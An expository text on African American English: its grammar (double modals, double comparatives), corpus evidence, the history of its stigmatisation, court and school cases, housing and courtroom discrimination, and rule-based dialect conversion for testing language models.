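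Labov suggested that "might" in "might could" is an adverb like "maybe", and Pullum made a similar suggestion in 2007. This would make "could" the only true modal and explain why it moves in questions. But adverbs don't take "not" as "might" does. Speakers say "I might not could understand you", but not "I possibly not could understand you". "Might" also can't appear everywhere that "maybe" can. People say "I expect us to maybe be able to get you one", but not "I expect us to might be able to get you one". Battistella therefore calls "might" a defective modal that modifies "could" as an adverb would. Other linguists instead treated "could" as a bare infinitive, but that doesn't easily explain why it can move in questions and take "n't".

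Elsman and Dubinsky accept both words as modals but argue that English has two kinds. When "might", "may" and "must" express certainty or doubt, they comment on whether the whole statement is true, as "not" does. They behave differently from other modals even in SAE, where "Can Adami convince Aloysius?" is a normal question and "Must it have rained last night?" is not. Elsman and Dubinsky derive "We might should go in" as follows:

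1. "Should" starts out higher in the structure than "might", although listeners hear "might" first.
2. "Should" has to move up to the position that holds the tense of the clause. "Might" has to reach a still higher position, where it can comment on the whole statement. Speakers don't pronounce this last move.
3. If "should" moved alone, it would block the path of "might". So "might" attaches to the front of "should", which produces "might should".
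4. The pair moves to the tense position together, and "might" can then go on to the higher one.

Rules that affect tensed verbs can therefore apply to "should" or to "might should", but not to "might" alone. A question makes no claim that could be true or false, so "might" need not move up and can stay behind, as in "Should we might cancel the trip?" This analysis accounts for most of the facts about questions and "have", but it wrongly rules out "might not could" and "might possibly could", so Elsman and Dubinsky add a separate structure for these that is closer to SAE. They suggest this structure arose when SAE speakers tried to interpret other people's double modals. They admit it is inefficient to have two structures for one construction.

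Hasty (2012), in *We might should oughta take a second look at this*, explains these cases with one structure. "Might" has its own position above the tense position, and "could" is in the tense position. Other words can then come between them, and "could" moves to the front of a question as any SAE modal would. Hasty's account also allows for "stranded" quantifiers, words such as "all" that stand apart from the noun they go with, as in SAE "the children have all left". Questions with both modals in front are harder to explain this way, because "might" is not in the tense position. Di Paolo's informants preferred to move both modals when the pair was "might should", so linguists can't dismiss such questions as mistakes. *Might should we consider this?*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, describes earlier experiments on these questions as having mixed results and methods too different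 to compare.

Elsman and Dubinsky state that a multiple modal always begins with "might", "may" or "must", but "used to could" has long been well attested. Morin and Grieve found many other exceptions, which also make it harder to believe that speakers memorise a short list of pairs. They found no decisive evidence on whether the first word is an adverb or a true modal. Of the accounts here, Hasty's covers the word-order facts most simply, but the data on questions are too uneven to decide between them.

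### Billions of words for a few thousand examples

Battistella estimated that about 20 million Americans use double modals, but they are rare in both writing and speech. The table shows the number of double modals that researchers have confirmed in large collections of English.

| Collection | Words | Double modals confirmed | Per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tweets, 2013–14 | 8.9 billion | 5,439 | 0.6 |
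| North American speech on YouTube | 1.2 billion | 1,035 | 0.9 |
| Spoken part of the Corpus of Contemporary American English | 127 million | 162 | 1.3 |
| Australian and New Zealand tweets | 1.0 billion | 314 | 0.3 |

At the first of these rates, a reader would find one double modal in about 1.6 million words, or roughly sixteen novels. The YouTube figure, from *Naturalistic Double Modals in North America* (Coats 2024), is a minimum because Coats checked only some of the possible cases. Small collections are nearly useless for measuring rates this low. *Double modals in contemporary British and Irish speech* (Coats 2023) describes two collections from the north-east of England, where the form is traditional. They contain 300,000 and 440,000 words, with one double modal each.

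For this reason most earlier researchers asked people which combinations they would use or accept, so the results depended on which ones the researchers thought to ask about. Morin and Grieve instead searched about 980 million tweets from 7 million users, each labelled with where it was posted. They looked for all 110 ordered pairs of eleven modals and found 10,137 candidates. They read every one and threw out those in which "may" was the month, "would" was a misspelling of "world", or the modals belonged to different clauses. That left 5,439 examples of 76 combinations, compared with 30 combinations in MultiMo.

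Morin and Grieve then mapped the examples across 3,075 counties, adjusting for how much text came from each. The familiar combinations, including "might can", "might could" and "may can", clustered in the South, from Virginia to Texas. Over half of the 76 combinations showed no regional pattern. The most common of these were "should would" (177 examples) and "would could" (171). They conclude that speakers across the country can create new double modals when they need them, and that no combination is strictly impossible.

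The conclusion is less secure for the scattered combinations than for the Southern ones. A person who types "should", changes it to "would" and forgets to delete the first word produces a tweet that still makes sense, so it could pass the check. Such slips would occur wherever people tweet, which fits the scattered pattern on the maps. But Morin and Grieve point out that Coats found a similarly long list of rare combinations in speech, after checking the videos by hand. The Southern combinations have a community that uses them and a fairly stable meaning, as we would expect if they follow a rule.

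### Black counties and "might can"

Within the South, double modals were frequent in tweets from the Deep South, from South Carolina to Louisiana, and relatively rare in those from West Virginia, eastern Kentucky and the nearby mountains, although they are usually seen as an Appalachian form. Morin and Grieve smoothed the map for each of the ten most common Southern combinations by comparing each county with its neighbours. They then compared the ranking of counties on each map with their ranking by share of Black residents in the 2010 census. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones. Nine of the ten correlations were positive. The highest was 0.51, for both "might can" and "must can", compared with 0.26 for "might could" and 0.12 for "might should".

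The correlations are moderate and describe counties, so they don't show who wrote the tweets, although Black Americans used Twitter somewhat more than average at the time. An older survey, the *Linguistic Atlas of the Gulf States*, recorded the race of its informants. The table gives the share of informants in each group whom the survey associated with each combination.

| Combination | White informants | Black informants |
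|---|---|---|
| might could | 19.8% | 18.7% |
| might can | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| might would | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| used to could | 5.8% | 7.7% |

The survey supports the claim that Black Southerners use a somewhat different mix of double modals, most clearly for "might would". It gives less support to Morin and Grieve's suggestion that "might can" was so common on Twitter because earlier researchers, who were mostly white and often studied white communities, had underestimated it. In this survey, "might could" was about three times as common as "might can" among Black informants too. Changes over time, the youth of Twitter's users or the difference between interviews and tweets may also help explain the Twitter result.

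### Scots-Irish, African American or neither

Most linguists have traced American double modals to the Scots-Irish, whose families had moved from Scotland to the north of Ireland in the seventeenth century and who settled in Appalachia in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Scots has double modals, and in both Scots and American English the later modal is often "can" or "could". Fennell and Butters (1996) considered whether Southerners had invented the form independently. They concluded that this explanation differed little from the Scots-Irish one, because settlers from Scots-Irish and northern British backgrounds had populated the areas where people use it.

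The Scots and American combinations don't match well, however. The typical Scots form is "will can", whereas American ones usually begin with "might" or "may". Coats notes that an English dialect dictionary of 1898–1905 recorded "will can" in southern Scotland and northern England but no combinations beginning with "may" or "might". Scots speakers do use "might could" and "might can" today, but that is weak evidence of what the settlers brought with them.

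Morin and Grieve propose that Black Southerners developed the Southern system of double modals and that white Southerners later adopted it. If double modals had spread from Scots-Irish settlements, they argue, Appalachia should now have many of them. The form would also have had to pass from poor mountain settlers to wealthier whites, and from them to enslaved people, before becoming most common among Black speakers. An origin among Black speakers would require fewer steps. Several creole languages, including Gullah in the United States and Jamaican Creole, also have double modals, so the Southern system might have come from the same kind of language contact. Morin and Grieve say this evidence is not conclusive and the question may never be settled.

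Some of the evidence counts against Morin and Grieve. "Must can" has one of the strongest links to Black counties, but it is also a northern British form. Coats reports that it received the highest average rating of the double modals in a survey of Scots speakers. Coats' YouTube maps show few double modals in Appalachia, as Morin and Grieve would expect, but also few in the heavily Black parts of the Deep South. Many of those recordings are of public meetings, where Black speakers may not use double modals. eWAVE's *Earlier African American Vernacular English/Double modals* lists them as absent from earlier AAE. If that is right, Black speakers adopted or invented them later. But a form this rare could easily be missing from the surviving records by chance.

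Zullo, Pfenninger and Schreier (2021), in *A pan-Atlantic 'multiple modal belt'?*, describe a continuum of multiple modals across Atlantic varieties of English, with different regions preferring different verbs in each position. They favour a Scots source, with later changes through contact in the Caribbean. Coats and Morin (2024), in *Double modals beyond the Atlantic*, found 314 examples in tweets from Australia and New Zealand, where nobody had thought of double modals as a local feature. "Will" or "'ll" came first in 151 of them, and none of the users mentioned Scotland in their profiles. Coats and Morin suggest that most English speakers can produce a double modal, but that communities differ in how acceptable they find it. That would explain isolated examples in Sydney, but not why Southerners settled on "might can" and "might could". The present evidence isn't enough to tell whether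 that preference has a Scots-Irish or an African American origin.

### One comparison, marked twice

In SAE, speakers add "-er" to short adjectives ("taller") and put "more" before long ones ("more expensive"). AAE speakers can do both at once. Green, in *African American English/Comparative adjective marking*, translates "He more taller than Bruce" as "He is taller than Bruce", exactly as she translates "He taller than Bruce". The extra "more" is therefore optional and doesn't add a second comparison. If h stands for height, both sentences mean

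h(he) > h(Bruce)

A real comparison of comparisons would be "He is taller than Bruce by more than Ann is taller than Charles", or

h(he) − h(Bruce) > h(Ann) − h(Charles)

This needs another difference to measure against, and "He more taller than Bruce" doesn't include one. "More" is redundant there, but redundancy is ordinary in grammar. In "these two books," SAE speakers mark the plural on both "these" and "books" although "two" already makes it clear.

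A double comparative needs an adjective that has its own comparative form, either regular, as in "more taller" and "more happier", or irregular, as in "more better" and "more worse". A speaker who has no "-er" form of "expensive" can only say "more expensive". Adjectives that SAE speakers compare either way, such as "friendly" ("friendlier" or "more friendly"), can also take both markers at once.

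Writers of Early Modern English, roughly from 1500 to 1700, used double comparatives in serious contexts. In Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, Prospero, a deposed duke, tells his daughter that he is "more better" than the poor man she takes him for. Writers also used double superlatives. Mark Antony speaks of "the most unkindest cut of all" in *Julius Caesar*, and in the King James Bible of 1611 the apostle Paul refers to "the most straitest sect of our religion". Grammarians later condemned the pattern, but SAE still has "lesser", which adds "-er" to "less", already a comparative.

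AAE may have inherited double comparatives from older English, but there is little evidence. In eWAVE's *Urban African American Vernacular English/Double comparatives and superlatives*, the linguist Walt Wolfram rated the pattern as pervasive or obligatory, and he gave rural AAE the same rating. Elsewhere in eWAVE, Alexander Kautzsch rated it as extremely rare in earlier AAE, as did Michael Montgomery for Appalachian English. eWAVE's example from earlier AAE is a speaker saying that "a pint would be more better" than a quart.

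The ratings suggest that double comparatives became much more common in AAE over time, but this is uncertain because different linguists judged the earlier and present-day varieties, and surviving records of earlier speech are limited. Even a high rating doesn't mean that listeners will hear the form often, since most sentences contain no comparison.

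## How these forms came to be called bad English

The grammarians who condemned double comparatives in the eighteenth century took their examples of the error from Shakespeare and Dryden, not from Black speakers. Educated writers gradually gave up these forms, and people came to hear them as signs of poor schooling. In the twentieth century, scholars and teachers passed a similar judgement on Black speech as a whole, including features such as habitual "be" that had played no part in the earlier debate about good writing.

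### Grammar books and a dictionary

Prescriptive grammar sets out how people ought to speak and write, whereas linguists describe how they do. Its best-known English author is Robert Lowth, a clergyman and Hebrew scholar who was later bishop of London. In the notes to *A short introduction to English grammar* (1762), he collected the mistakes of famous writers. According to hellog (2019), a blog on the history of English, his targets included "more braver", "lesser", "worser" and the Bible's "most straitest". The writers he faulted included Dryden, who had himself criticised double comparison. Lowth accepted "most highest" in an old translation of the Psalms because, he reasoned, God is higher than the highest.

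Lowth's first edition had no rule against double negatives. He added one in 1763, stating that two negatives in English destroy one another. James Greenwood had published much the same rule in 1711. Lindley Murray copied Lowth's rule into his *English Grammar* of 1795, which American schools used for decades. The rule rests on a mistaken analogy with arithmetic, discussed in an earlier section. Educated writers had largely stopped using negative concord before Greenwood wrote, so the grammarians probably did not cause the change, but they gave people a reason to look down on those who still used it. Lowth may deserve less blame than he gets. The Grolier Club's *The Lowth Years* ranks him second only to Murray in influence among the century's grammarians, but argues that readers mistake him for a strict prescriptivist when he knew that English has different registers.

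"Ain't" caused its greatest public row in 1961, when the G. & C. Merriam Company published *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*. The 1934 edition had labelled the word dialectal or illiterate. Philip Gove, the new editor, thought a dictionary should record usage. His entry described "ain't" as disapproved of by many and more common in less educated speech, but also used by many cultivated speakers, especially in "ain't I". The company announced in its publicity that the word had won official recognition, and newspapers concluded that anything was now permitted. The head of a rival publisher tried to buy Merriam. When that failed, his company published the *American Heritage Dictionary* (1969), which had a panel of writers and public figures vote on disputed usage.

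Critics attacked Gove's dictionary for accepting "ain't", but most overlooked the second half of his entry. There he labelled the word substandard when it meant "has not" or "have not", as in "She ain't gone".

### Careless English or old English

White writers of the early twentieth century usually explained Black speech in one of two ways. Ambrose Gonzales, a South Carolina newspaper publisher, blamed the speakers. In *The Black Border* (1922), he described Gullah, the creole of the South Carolina and Georgia coast, as the peasant English of early settlers spoken by careless people, and he included the shape of their lips and noses in his explanation.

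George Philip Krapp, a professor of English at Columbia University, thought instead that Black Southerners had kept older British forms that most white speakers had lost. Hans Kurath, who later directed a major survey of American dialects, wrote in 1928 that Black Southerners mostly spoke like white people of the same area and education. This account fits some features well, since "ain't", negative concord and double comparatives all have a long history in England. It also removed the insult of the earlier explanation. But Krapp and Kurath allowed for almost nothing that Black speakers had brought from Africa or developed themselves, and describing a form as a relic still implies that it is out of date.

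The historian Carter G. Woodson complained in *The Mis-Education of the Negro* (1933) that schools taught Black pupils to scoff at their dialect instead of studying its African background. Lorenzo Dow Turner, a Black linguist, supplied evidence for such a background. He recorded Gullah speakers from the early 1930s and studied several West African languages, which earlier writers on Gullah had not done. *Africanisms in the Gullah Dialect* (1949) lists several thousand words of African origin, most of them personal names. Turner's work undermined the view that Gullah was only English spoken badly. It did not settle where AAE came from, because Gullah is a separate variety from the AAE spoken in Harlem or Detroit.

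### The claim that Black children lacked language

In the mid-1960s the federal government began to fund preschools to prepare poor children for school. Carl Bereiter and Siegfried Engelmann, who ran one in Illinois, described their method in *Teaching Disadvantaged Children in the Preschool* (1966). They reported that the Black four-year-olds they taught communicated by gestures, single words and badly connected phrases such as "They mine". They believed that the children learned whole phrases as "giant words" that they could not take apart. Bereiter and Engelmann thought the children lacked a language fit for reasoning, a view known as the verbal deprivation hypothesis, or deficit theory. They therefore drilled the children in full SAE sentences. A child who answered a question with "In the tree" had to say "The squirrel is in the tree".

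Labov (1969) replied in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* that the psychologists had mistaken children's fear for a lack of language. He argued that the children's silence was a defence against a threatening situation, and that a researcher could produce or remove it by changing the situation. In one interview, a large, friendly white man placed a toy in front of a Black boy and asked him to describe it. The boy answered in a word or two at a time, with long silences in between.

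Labov's colleague Clarence Robins, a Black man who had grown up in Harlem, at first had little more success in getting an eight-year-old named Leon to talk, even about topics such as fighting. For the next session, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat down on the floor and used words that children are not supposed to say to adults. The two boys interrupted each other to get a turn to speak. Leon's vocabulary and grammar could not have changed between the two sessions, so the first session had not measured them.

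Labov also asked teenage boys to repeat sentences word for word. Given "I asked Alvin if he knows how to play basketball", some answered "I ax Alvin do he know how to play basketball". To do this, they had to understand the SAE sentence and restate its meaning in their own grammar, in which an embedded question has no "if" and keeps the word order of a direct question.

His most famous witness was Larry, a 15-year-old member of the Jets, who explained why no one goes to heaven "'cause it ain't no heaven for you to go to". In SAE, that is "because there isn't any heaven for you to go to". Labov set out Larry's argument as a series of steps:

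1. Everyone has a different idea of what God is like.
2. So nobody really knows that God exists.
3. If there is a heaven, God made it.
4. If God does not exist, he could not have made heaven.
5. So heaven does not exist, and nobody can go there.

Labov compared Larry with Charles, a college-educated Black adult who was asked about witchcraft. Charles spoke in something close to SAE, with many qualifications, and Labov judged that most of the extra words added nothing.

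This comparison is the weakest part of the essay. It involves only two speakers, and Labov chose both. The British educationist John Honey objected that Labov had done much of Larry's reasoning for him. Larry's argument also has a gap, because step 5 requires that God not exist, while step 2 establishes only that nobody knows. Still, Bereiter and Engelmann had claimed that the children's language could not express such reasoning, and a single speaker who reasons from "if" to "therefore" in AAE is enough to refute that claim, even if he reasons badly.

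A more serious difficulty is that Bereiter and Engelmann wrote about four-year-olds, while Leon was eight and Larry fifteen. Wyatt's figures on the copula, reported earlier, fill part of this gap, since children of about three already left out "is" only where adults do. Steffensen (1978) also used a long-term study of two children acquiring the dialect to examine the deprivation claims. Two children is a small sample, but researchers who follow a child over time can hear far more than a tester does in one sitting.

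Labov's essay also criticised Basil Bernstein, a British sociologist who had contrasted the "restricted" code of working-class speech with the "elaborated" code that schools expect. Bernstein did not publish a reply until 1997. Bolander and Watts (2009) re-read both men's work and suggested that their views may have been closer than people had assumed. If so, Labov overstated his case against Bernstein, but his case against Bereiter and Engelmann doesn't depend on that one.

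### The Ann Arbor ruling

In July 1977, fifteen Black children from a small public housing project sued the school district of Ann Arbor, Michigan. They attended, or were about to attend, Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School, where about 80% of the pupils were white, and they were having trouble learning to read. Their lawyers complained that the school had overlooked the children's dialect and classed them as having emotional or learning problems.

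In *Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School Children v. Ann Arbor School District*, Joiner (1979) explained that he had dismissed the claims about cultural, social and economic deprivation. One claim remained, under a federal law that requires schools to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers". The eleven children still in the case wanted the school to take their home language into account when teaching them to read SAE; they did not ask for lessons in AAE.

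Several linguists testified for the children. The district called no witnesses, according to the Ann Arbor District Library's *Black English Case*. Joiner accepted that AAE was a distinct system with its own grammar, and he listed features such as habitual "be". He also found that the children and their teachers understood each other perfectly well, and that the barrier came from how teachers responded to the children's speech. He reasoned that children whose teachers treat their speech as wrong may become ashamed of it and may resist reading lessons that seem to reject their mothers and friends. His evidence for this came largely from the experts' general research, which is weaker support than a measurement at King School would have been.

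Joiner ordered the district to help its teachers recognise AAE and use that knowledge in teaching children to read SAE. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, describe the case as the first successful one on behalf of AAE speakers. The ruling was only a partial victory for the linguists' view, because Joiner wrote that much of AAE grammar was simpler than SAE grammar. AAE's habitual "be" and perfective "done", however, make distinctions that SAE verbs don't.

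The school board voted to appeal and then changed its mind. Teachers at King began training in September 1979, and a year later the district told Joiner that the programme had benefited pupils and teachers. In Katherine Green's *Black English Ruling's Impact Substantial* (1979), a local newspaper report, King teachers said that colleagues across the country were re-examining how they taught. The district and the teachers had a stake in the programme, and reading scores would have been better evidence than their opinions.

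### Oakland and the Linguistic Society

On 18 December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, passed a resolution that recognised Ebonics as the primary language of its African American pupils. The board wanted to raise their low reading and language scores, give them access to bilingual education funds, and pay extra to teachers who knew both Ebonics and English. Many people took this to mean that Oakland planned to teach Ebonics in place of SAE, and some of the fiercest critics were Black. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson denounced the plan at first but later supported it. The federal education secretary ruled out bilingual funds for it.

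The wording of the board's resolution explains some of this. The board amended the resolution on 15 January 1997, by seven votes to none. The table compares the December text, from Education Week's *Full Text of ‘Ebonics’ Resolution Adopted by Oakland Board* (1997), with the January text, from LINGUIST List's *Revised Oakland resolution on Ebonics* (1997).

| Subject | December 1996 | January 1997 |
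|---|---|---|
| Origin | "genetically based and not a dialect of English" | Has "origins in West and Niger-Congo languages" and is more than a dialect of English |
| Who uses it | The primary language of African American pupils | Language patterns that many African American pupils bring to school |
| Language of teaching | Both the pupils' primary language and English | A programme to move pupils from their home patterns to English |
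| Main aims | To maintain the home language and help pupils master English | To help pupils master English, while respecting the home language |

Linguists call languages "genetically" related when they descend from a common ancestor, and the January wording suggests that the board had meant something like this. Many readers thought the word referred to biology. The board's claim that Ebonics is not English was a larger problem, given how much AAE shares with SAE. The board had a practical reason to make this claim, because federal bilingual funds were for pupils whose first language was not English.

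That January, the Linguistic Society of America met in Chicago and approved its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which Rickford had drafted. The resolution called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and said that descriptions such as "lazy" and "broken English" were incorrect and demeaning. It did not endorse the claim that AAE was a separate language, and it noted that the distinction between languages and dialects is mostly social and political. For example, speakers of different Chinese "dialects" can't understand each other, while speakers of Swedish and Norwegian generally can.

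The linguists also praised Oakland's commitment to SAE and judged its approach educationally sound, citing evidence from Sweden, the United States and elsewhere. They were experts on whether AAE has rules, and three decades of research supported their view that it does. There was much less evidence on the separate question of whether a teaching method raises reading scores.

### Looking for a flat by telephone

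AAE's poor reputation can also harm people outside school, whether they speak AAE or only sound as if they might. John Baugh, an African American linguist who grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans. His experience of looking for a flat near San Francisco led to an experiment. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, picked landlords from newspaper advertisements in five localities. Baugh rang each of them three times, at least half an hour apart, once in each dialect and in random order. He gave a different name and return number each time, but always opened with "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper."

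The table shows how often he obtained an appointment to see the flat.

| Locality | Black share of population | AAE | Chicano English | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 42.9% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 43.9% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 10.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 2.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 0.3% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

In Woodside, which was about 95% white, requests in AAE got 25 appointments from 87 landlords, while requests in SAE got 61. Across the five places, the success rate for SAE stayed between 58% and 72%, but the rate for AAE fell steadily as the Black share of the population dropped below Oakland's. In East Palo Alto, AAE did better than SAE.

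Purnell and colleagues compared each figure with a 50% success rate expected by chance, but landlords don't decide at random. The comparison between dialects is more convincing, because the same landlords heard the same man ask about the same flat. Still, a single caller who knew the purpose of the study might have sounded less hopeful in one voice than in another, or might have exaggerated the dialects. To check for exaggeration, the researchers played recordings of Baugh and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who had to choose each speaker's sex and one of three ethnic groups. Guessing would give one right answer in six, but listeners identified even Baugh's least recognisable voice as he intended more than four times in five. His dialects were therefore recognisable, though he and his listeners may have shared the same stereotypes.

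Baugh's opening sentence is grammatical in SAE in all three versions, so a landlord who decided from it alone was judging pronunciation. In a further experiment, listeners identified the dialect better than chance from the word "hello". US law forbids landlords to refuse people because of their race, but a caller who is told that the apartment is taken has little reason to suspect discrimination.

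### What the court hears

Court reporters type testimony as witnesses speak, and lawyers and judges depend on that record. The reporters must pass a test at 95% or 98% accuracy, but the test doesn't cover dialects such as AAE. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played recordings of everyday AAE sentences to 27 working court reporters in Philadelphia and asked them to transcribe and paraphrase each one. Their accuracy was 82.9%, and errors changed the content in 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, according to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019).

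Accuracy was lower for whole sentences. King and Rickford report that the court reporters transcribed 59.5% of them correctly and paraphrased 33% correctly, so they often wrote down the right words without knowing what they meant. In an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), one wrote "That cop partner been got transferred" as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The speaker had stressed "been" to show that the transfer happened long ago, but the court reporter mistook it for a name.

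The comparison with 95% isn't exact, since the certification test uses different material and a court reporter in a real trial can ask a witness to repeat something. Poor recordings probably don't explain the errors. In a pilot study, six AAE speakers transcribed and paraphrased all 32 sentences correctly, while ten people who did not speak AAE got 45% right. Those ten were right only 10% of the time on habitual "be" and stressed "been".

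Rickford and King (2016), in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, found errors in a police transcript of a 2015 telephone call from a California jail. The transcriber changed "They done tore that room up" to "They just tore that room up". When the suspect said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning "I'm about to be admitted", the transcriber wrote "I'm fit to be admitted".

Rachel Jeantel, 19, was the leading prosecution witness when George Zimmerman stood trial in Florida in 2013 for killing Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old. She had been on the phone with Martin until moments before his death. In nearly six hours of testimony, she said he had been trying to get away from Zimmerman, which contradicted Zimmerman's account. People online called her an idiot who could barely form a sentence. One juror later described her as hard to understand and not credible. Another said nobody mentioned her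 in more than sixteen hours of deliberation. The jury acquitted Zimmerman.

Rickford and King analysed almost fifteen hours of Jeantel's recorded speech. She left out "is" or "are" in 77% of the places where AAE allows it, but never at the end of a clause, and she kept the verb in "I'm". She left out "is" or "are" most often before "gonna" (93%) and least often before a noun phrase (40%), much as Labov had found among the Jets more than forty years earlier. She left the -s off verbs such as "makes" in 119 cases out of 120, but off plurals in only 42 out of 157. Carelessness would not explain why she treated the two endings so differently.

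It's harder to show that Jeantel's dialect decided the outcome. She spoke in a low, breathy voice in a large courtroom with bad acoustics. She also quoted Martin using an insulting word for a white person, which offended most of the jurors. Rickford and King think that unfamiliar grammar, these other factors and racial prejudice all contributed, and a single trial can't separate their effects. But some of the misunderstandings were about language and affected evidence on the central question. According to one transcript of an earlier interview, Jeantel said she couldn't hear Martin say "Get off". In *Rachel Jeantel's language in the Zimmerman trial*, published on Language Log, Rickford thought the recording sounded more like "I could, an' it was Trayvon", which means the opposite.

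Experiments can vary the dialect while keeping the case the same. King and Rickford cite a 2019 study of mock jurors by Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver. When defendants and defence witnesses spoke AAE rather than a mainstream variety, the jurors found them less credible and less educated, and gave more guilty verdicts. Later sections cover whether language models make similar judgements.

### Should schools insist on SAE?

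One can argue for insisting on SAE without claiming that AAE is illogical. Joiner accepted that AAE had a grammar and still held that a major goal of any school system is to teach children the language in which society does its business, science and government. The children's lawyers agreed, and described the suit as an attempt to save another generation from functional illiteracy. On this view, pupils who will be applying for jobs and flats in ten years can't wait for employers and landlords to give up their prejudices, and a teacher who leaves "she tall" uncorrected out of respect puts them at a disadvantage.

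Lisa Delpit, an African American educator, made a version of this argument in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). She wrote that middle-class children learn at home the forms that carry power, so teachers who avoid direct instruction mainly disadvantage poor and Black children. Engelmann's later direct-instruction programme, a descendant of the Illinois preschool, did better than most of its rivals in a large federal comparison in the 1970s, though that result doesn't show he was right about why the pupils needed such teaching.

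Almost nobody in these disputes opposed teaching SAE, and both the Linguistic Society and the Oakland board supported it. The question was how to teach it. Marking "they mine" as a mistake doesn't show the child the SAE rule, because the child is already following a different rule. A teacher can instead set it beside "they're mine" and explain that the two belong to different varieties and when to use each. The experts in Joiner called this kind of choice switching between varieties, and observed that successful Black pupils commonly learn to do it.

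Limited evidence from two studies favours the comparison method. Hanni Taylor, who taught at Aurora University, spent eleven weeks contrasting AAE and SAE with one group of Black students and taught another group in the usual way. AAE features in written SAE fell by 59% in the first group and rose by 8.5% in the second. Gary Simpkins and colleagues wrote *Bridge* (1977), a series of readers that began in AAE and moved by stages to SAE. They reported that pupils using it gained 6.2 months in reading scores over a four-month trial, compared with 1.6 months for pupils in ordinary classes. Taylor's groups were small, and Simpkins was testing his own materials. The publisher dropped *Bridge* after objections to AAE in schoolbooks, so nobody found out whether the gains would last.

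Dialect may also explain less of the reading gap than both sides supposed. In *Literacy Among African-American Youth*, Labov argued that young inner-city children arrive at kindergarten eager to learn and without the severe handicap they end up with. If the gap widens during the school years, a dialect the children spoke from the beginning can't be the whole cause.

SAE grammar lessons would not remove all the harms described above. Landlords in Baugh's study turned away a man whose opening sentence contained no AAE grammar. Lessons would have had to change his accent too, which is much harder to do and to justify. In court, it is easier to train court reporters to understand AAE, because there are far fewer of them than AAE speakers and transcription is their profession. A witness under cross-examination is also in a poor position to translate for them.

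## Dialect benchmarks made by rule-based conversion

To measure a dialect gap, researchers need pairs of test items that differ only in dialect. They can make these pairs by writing a program that applies grammatical rules to existing SAE items. This method costs little, and the program changes only what its rules specify.

People who rewrite text often change more than the dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of AAE tweets that paid online workers had rewritten in SAE. The workers were asked to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, although they were asked to keep all but one. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its SAE version, so a model that responds badly to the AAE tweets may be responding to the swearing.

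### Eleven rules for AAE

The first large benchmark of this kind for AAE came from Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*. They started from GLUE, a collection of SAE tests in which a model might decide whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Their program converts an item in four steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and works out which words depend on which.
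2. For each rule, the program looks for the grammatical pattern that the rule needs.
3. Where it finds the pattern, it rewrites the words.
4. It keeps the original correct answer.

The negative concord rule applies to a negated verb with an indefinite object. It turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but does not change "the camera". The null copula rule follows Labov's principle and removes "is" or "are" only where SAE speakers could contract it, so "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". This rule belongs to a group for helping verbs, in which the program applies the conversion to "ain't" first. Other rules cover "done", stressed "been", verb endings, possessives and "it" in place of "there", as in "It's some milk in the fridge". A separate step replaces individual words, using 1,988 SAE words and AAE equivalents that the researchers had extracted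 from TwitterAAE and checked by hand.

Some of the rules oversimplify the grammar. When a past-tense verb comes with a time phrase such as "yesterday", the program puts "done" or "been" before the verb with equal probability. Stressed "been" places an event in the distant past, so half the time the program adds a meaning that contradicts "yesterday". The word swaps can also go wrong, as when the program replaced "right" with "rite" in a sentence about a church. "Rite" is a common informal spelling of "right", but it also means a religious ceremony.

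Ziems and colleagues also tried a neural program trained to imitate AAE tweets. Its output was more varied, but it sometimes invented or dropped details. Such errors can change the correct answer to a test item, which is a worse problem for a benchmark than monotonous sentences.

### Probabilities from a linguistic atlas

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 varieties of English, with rules for 189 of the 235 features in eWAVE. Of these rules, 118 apply to urban AAE. *DiaLLM* (2026) uses VALUE to test how well models handle dialect. Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which gave poorer answers to questions in less prestigious dialects, especially when the questions also contained typing errors.

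Multi-VALUE takes the probability of each change from eWAVE's ratings.

| eWAVE's rating of the feature in a variety | Chance that the program applies the rule |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| Extremely rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

In urban AAE, "ain't" for a negated "be" and double comparatives both have the highest rating, so the program always inserts them. Double modals have the middle rating in eWAVE's *Datapoint Urban African American Vernacular English/Double modals*, so the program inserts them with a probability of 60%.

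Take the SAE sentence "This road isn't safe, but we could take a shorter one." With these three rules, the conversion goes as follows:

1. The parser identifies "is" as a form of "be" with a negation attached, "could" as a modal that goes with "take", and "shorter" as a comparative adjective.
2. The rule for "ain't" replaces "isn't", which gives "This road ain't safe, but we could take a shorter one."
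3. Six times in ten, the double modal rule adds "might", which gives "This road ain't safe, but we might could take a shorter one."
4. The double comparative rule adds "more", which gives "This road ain't safe, but we might could take a more shorter one."

In a full conversion, the program would also apply any other urban AAE rules whose patterns it found.

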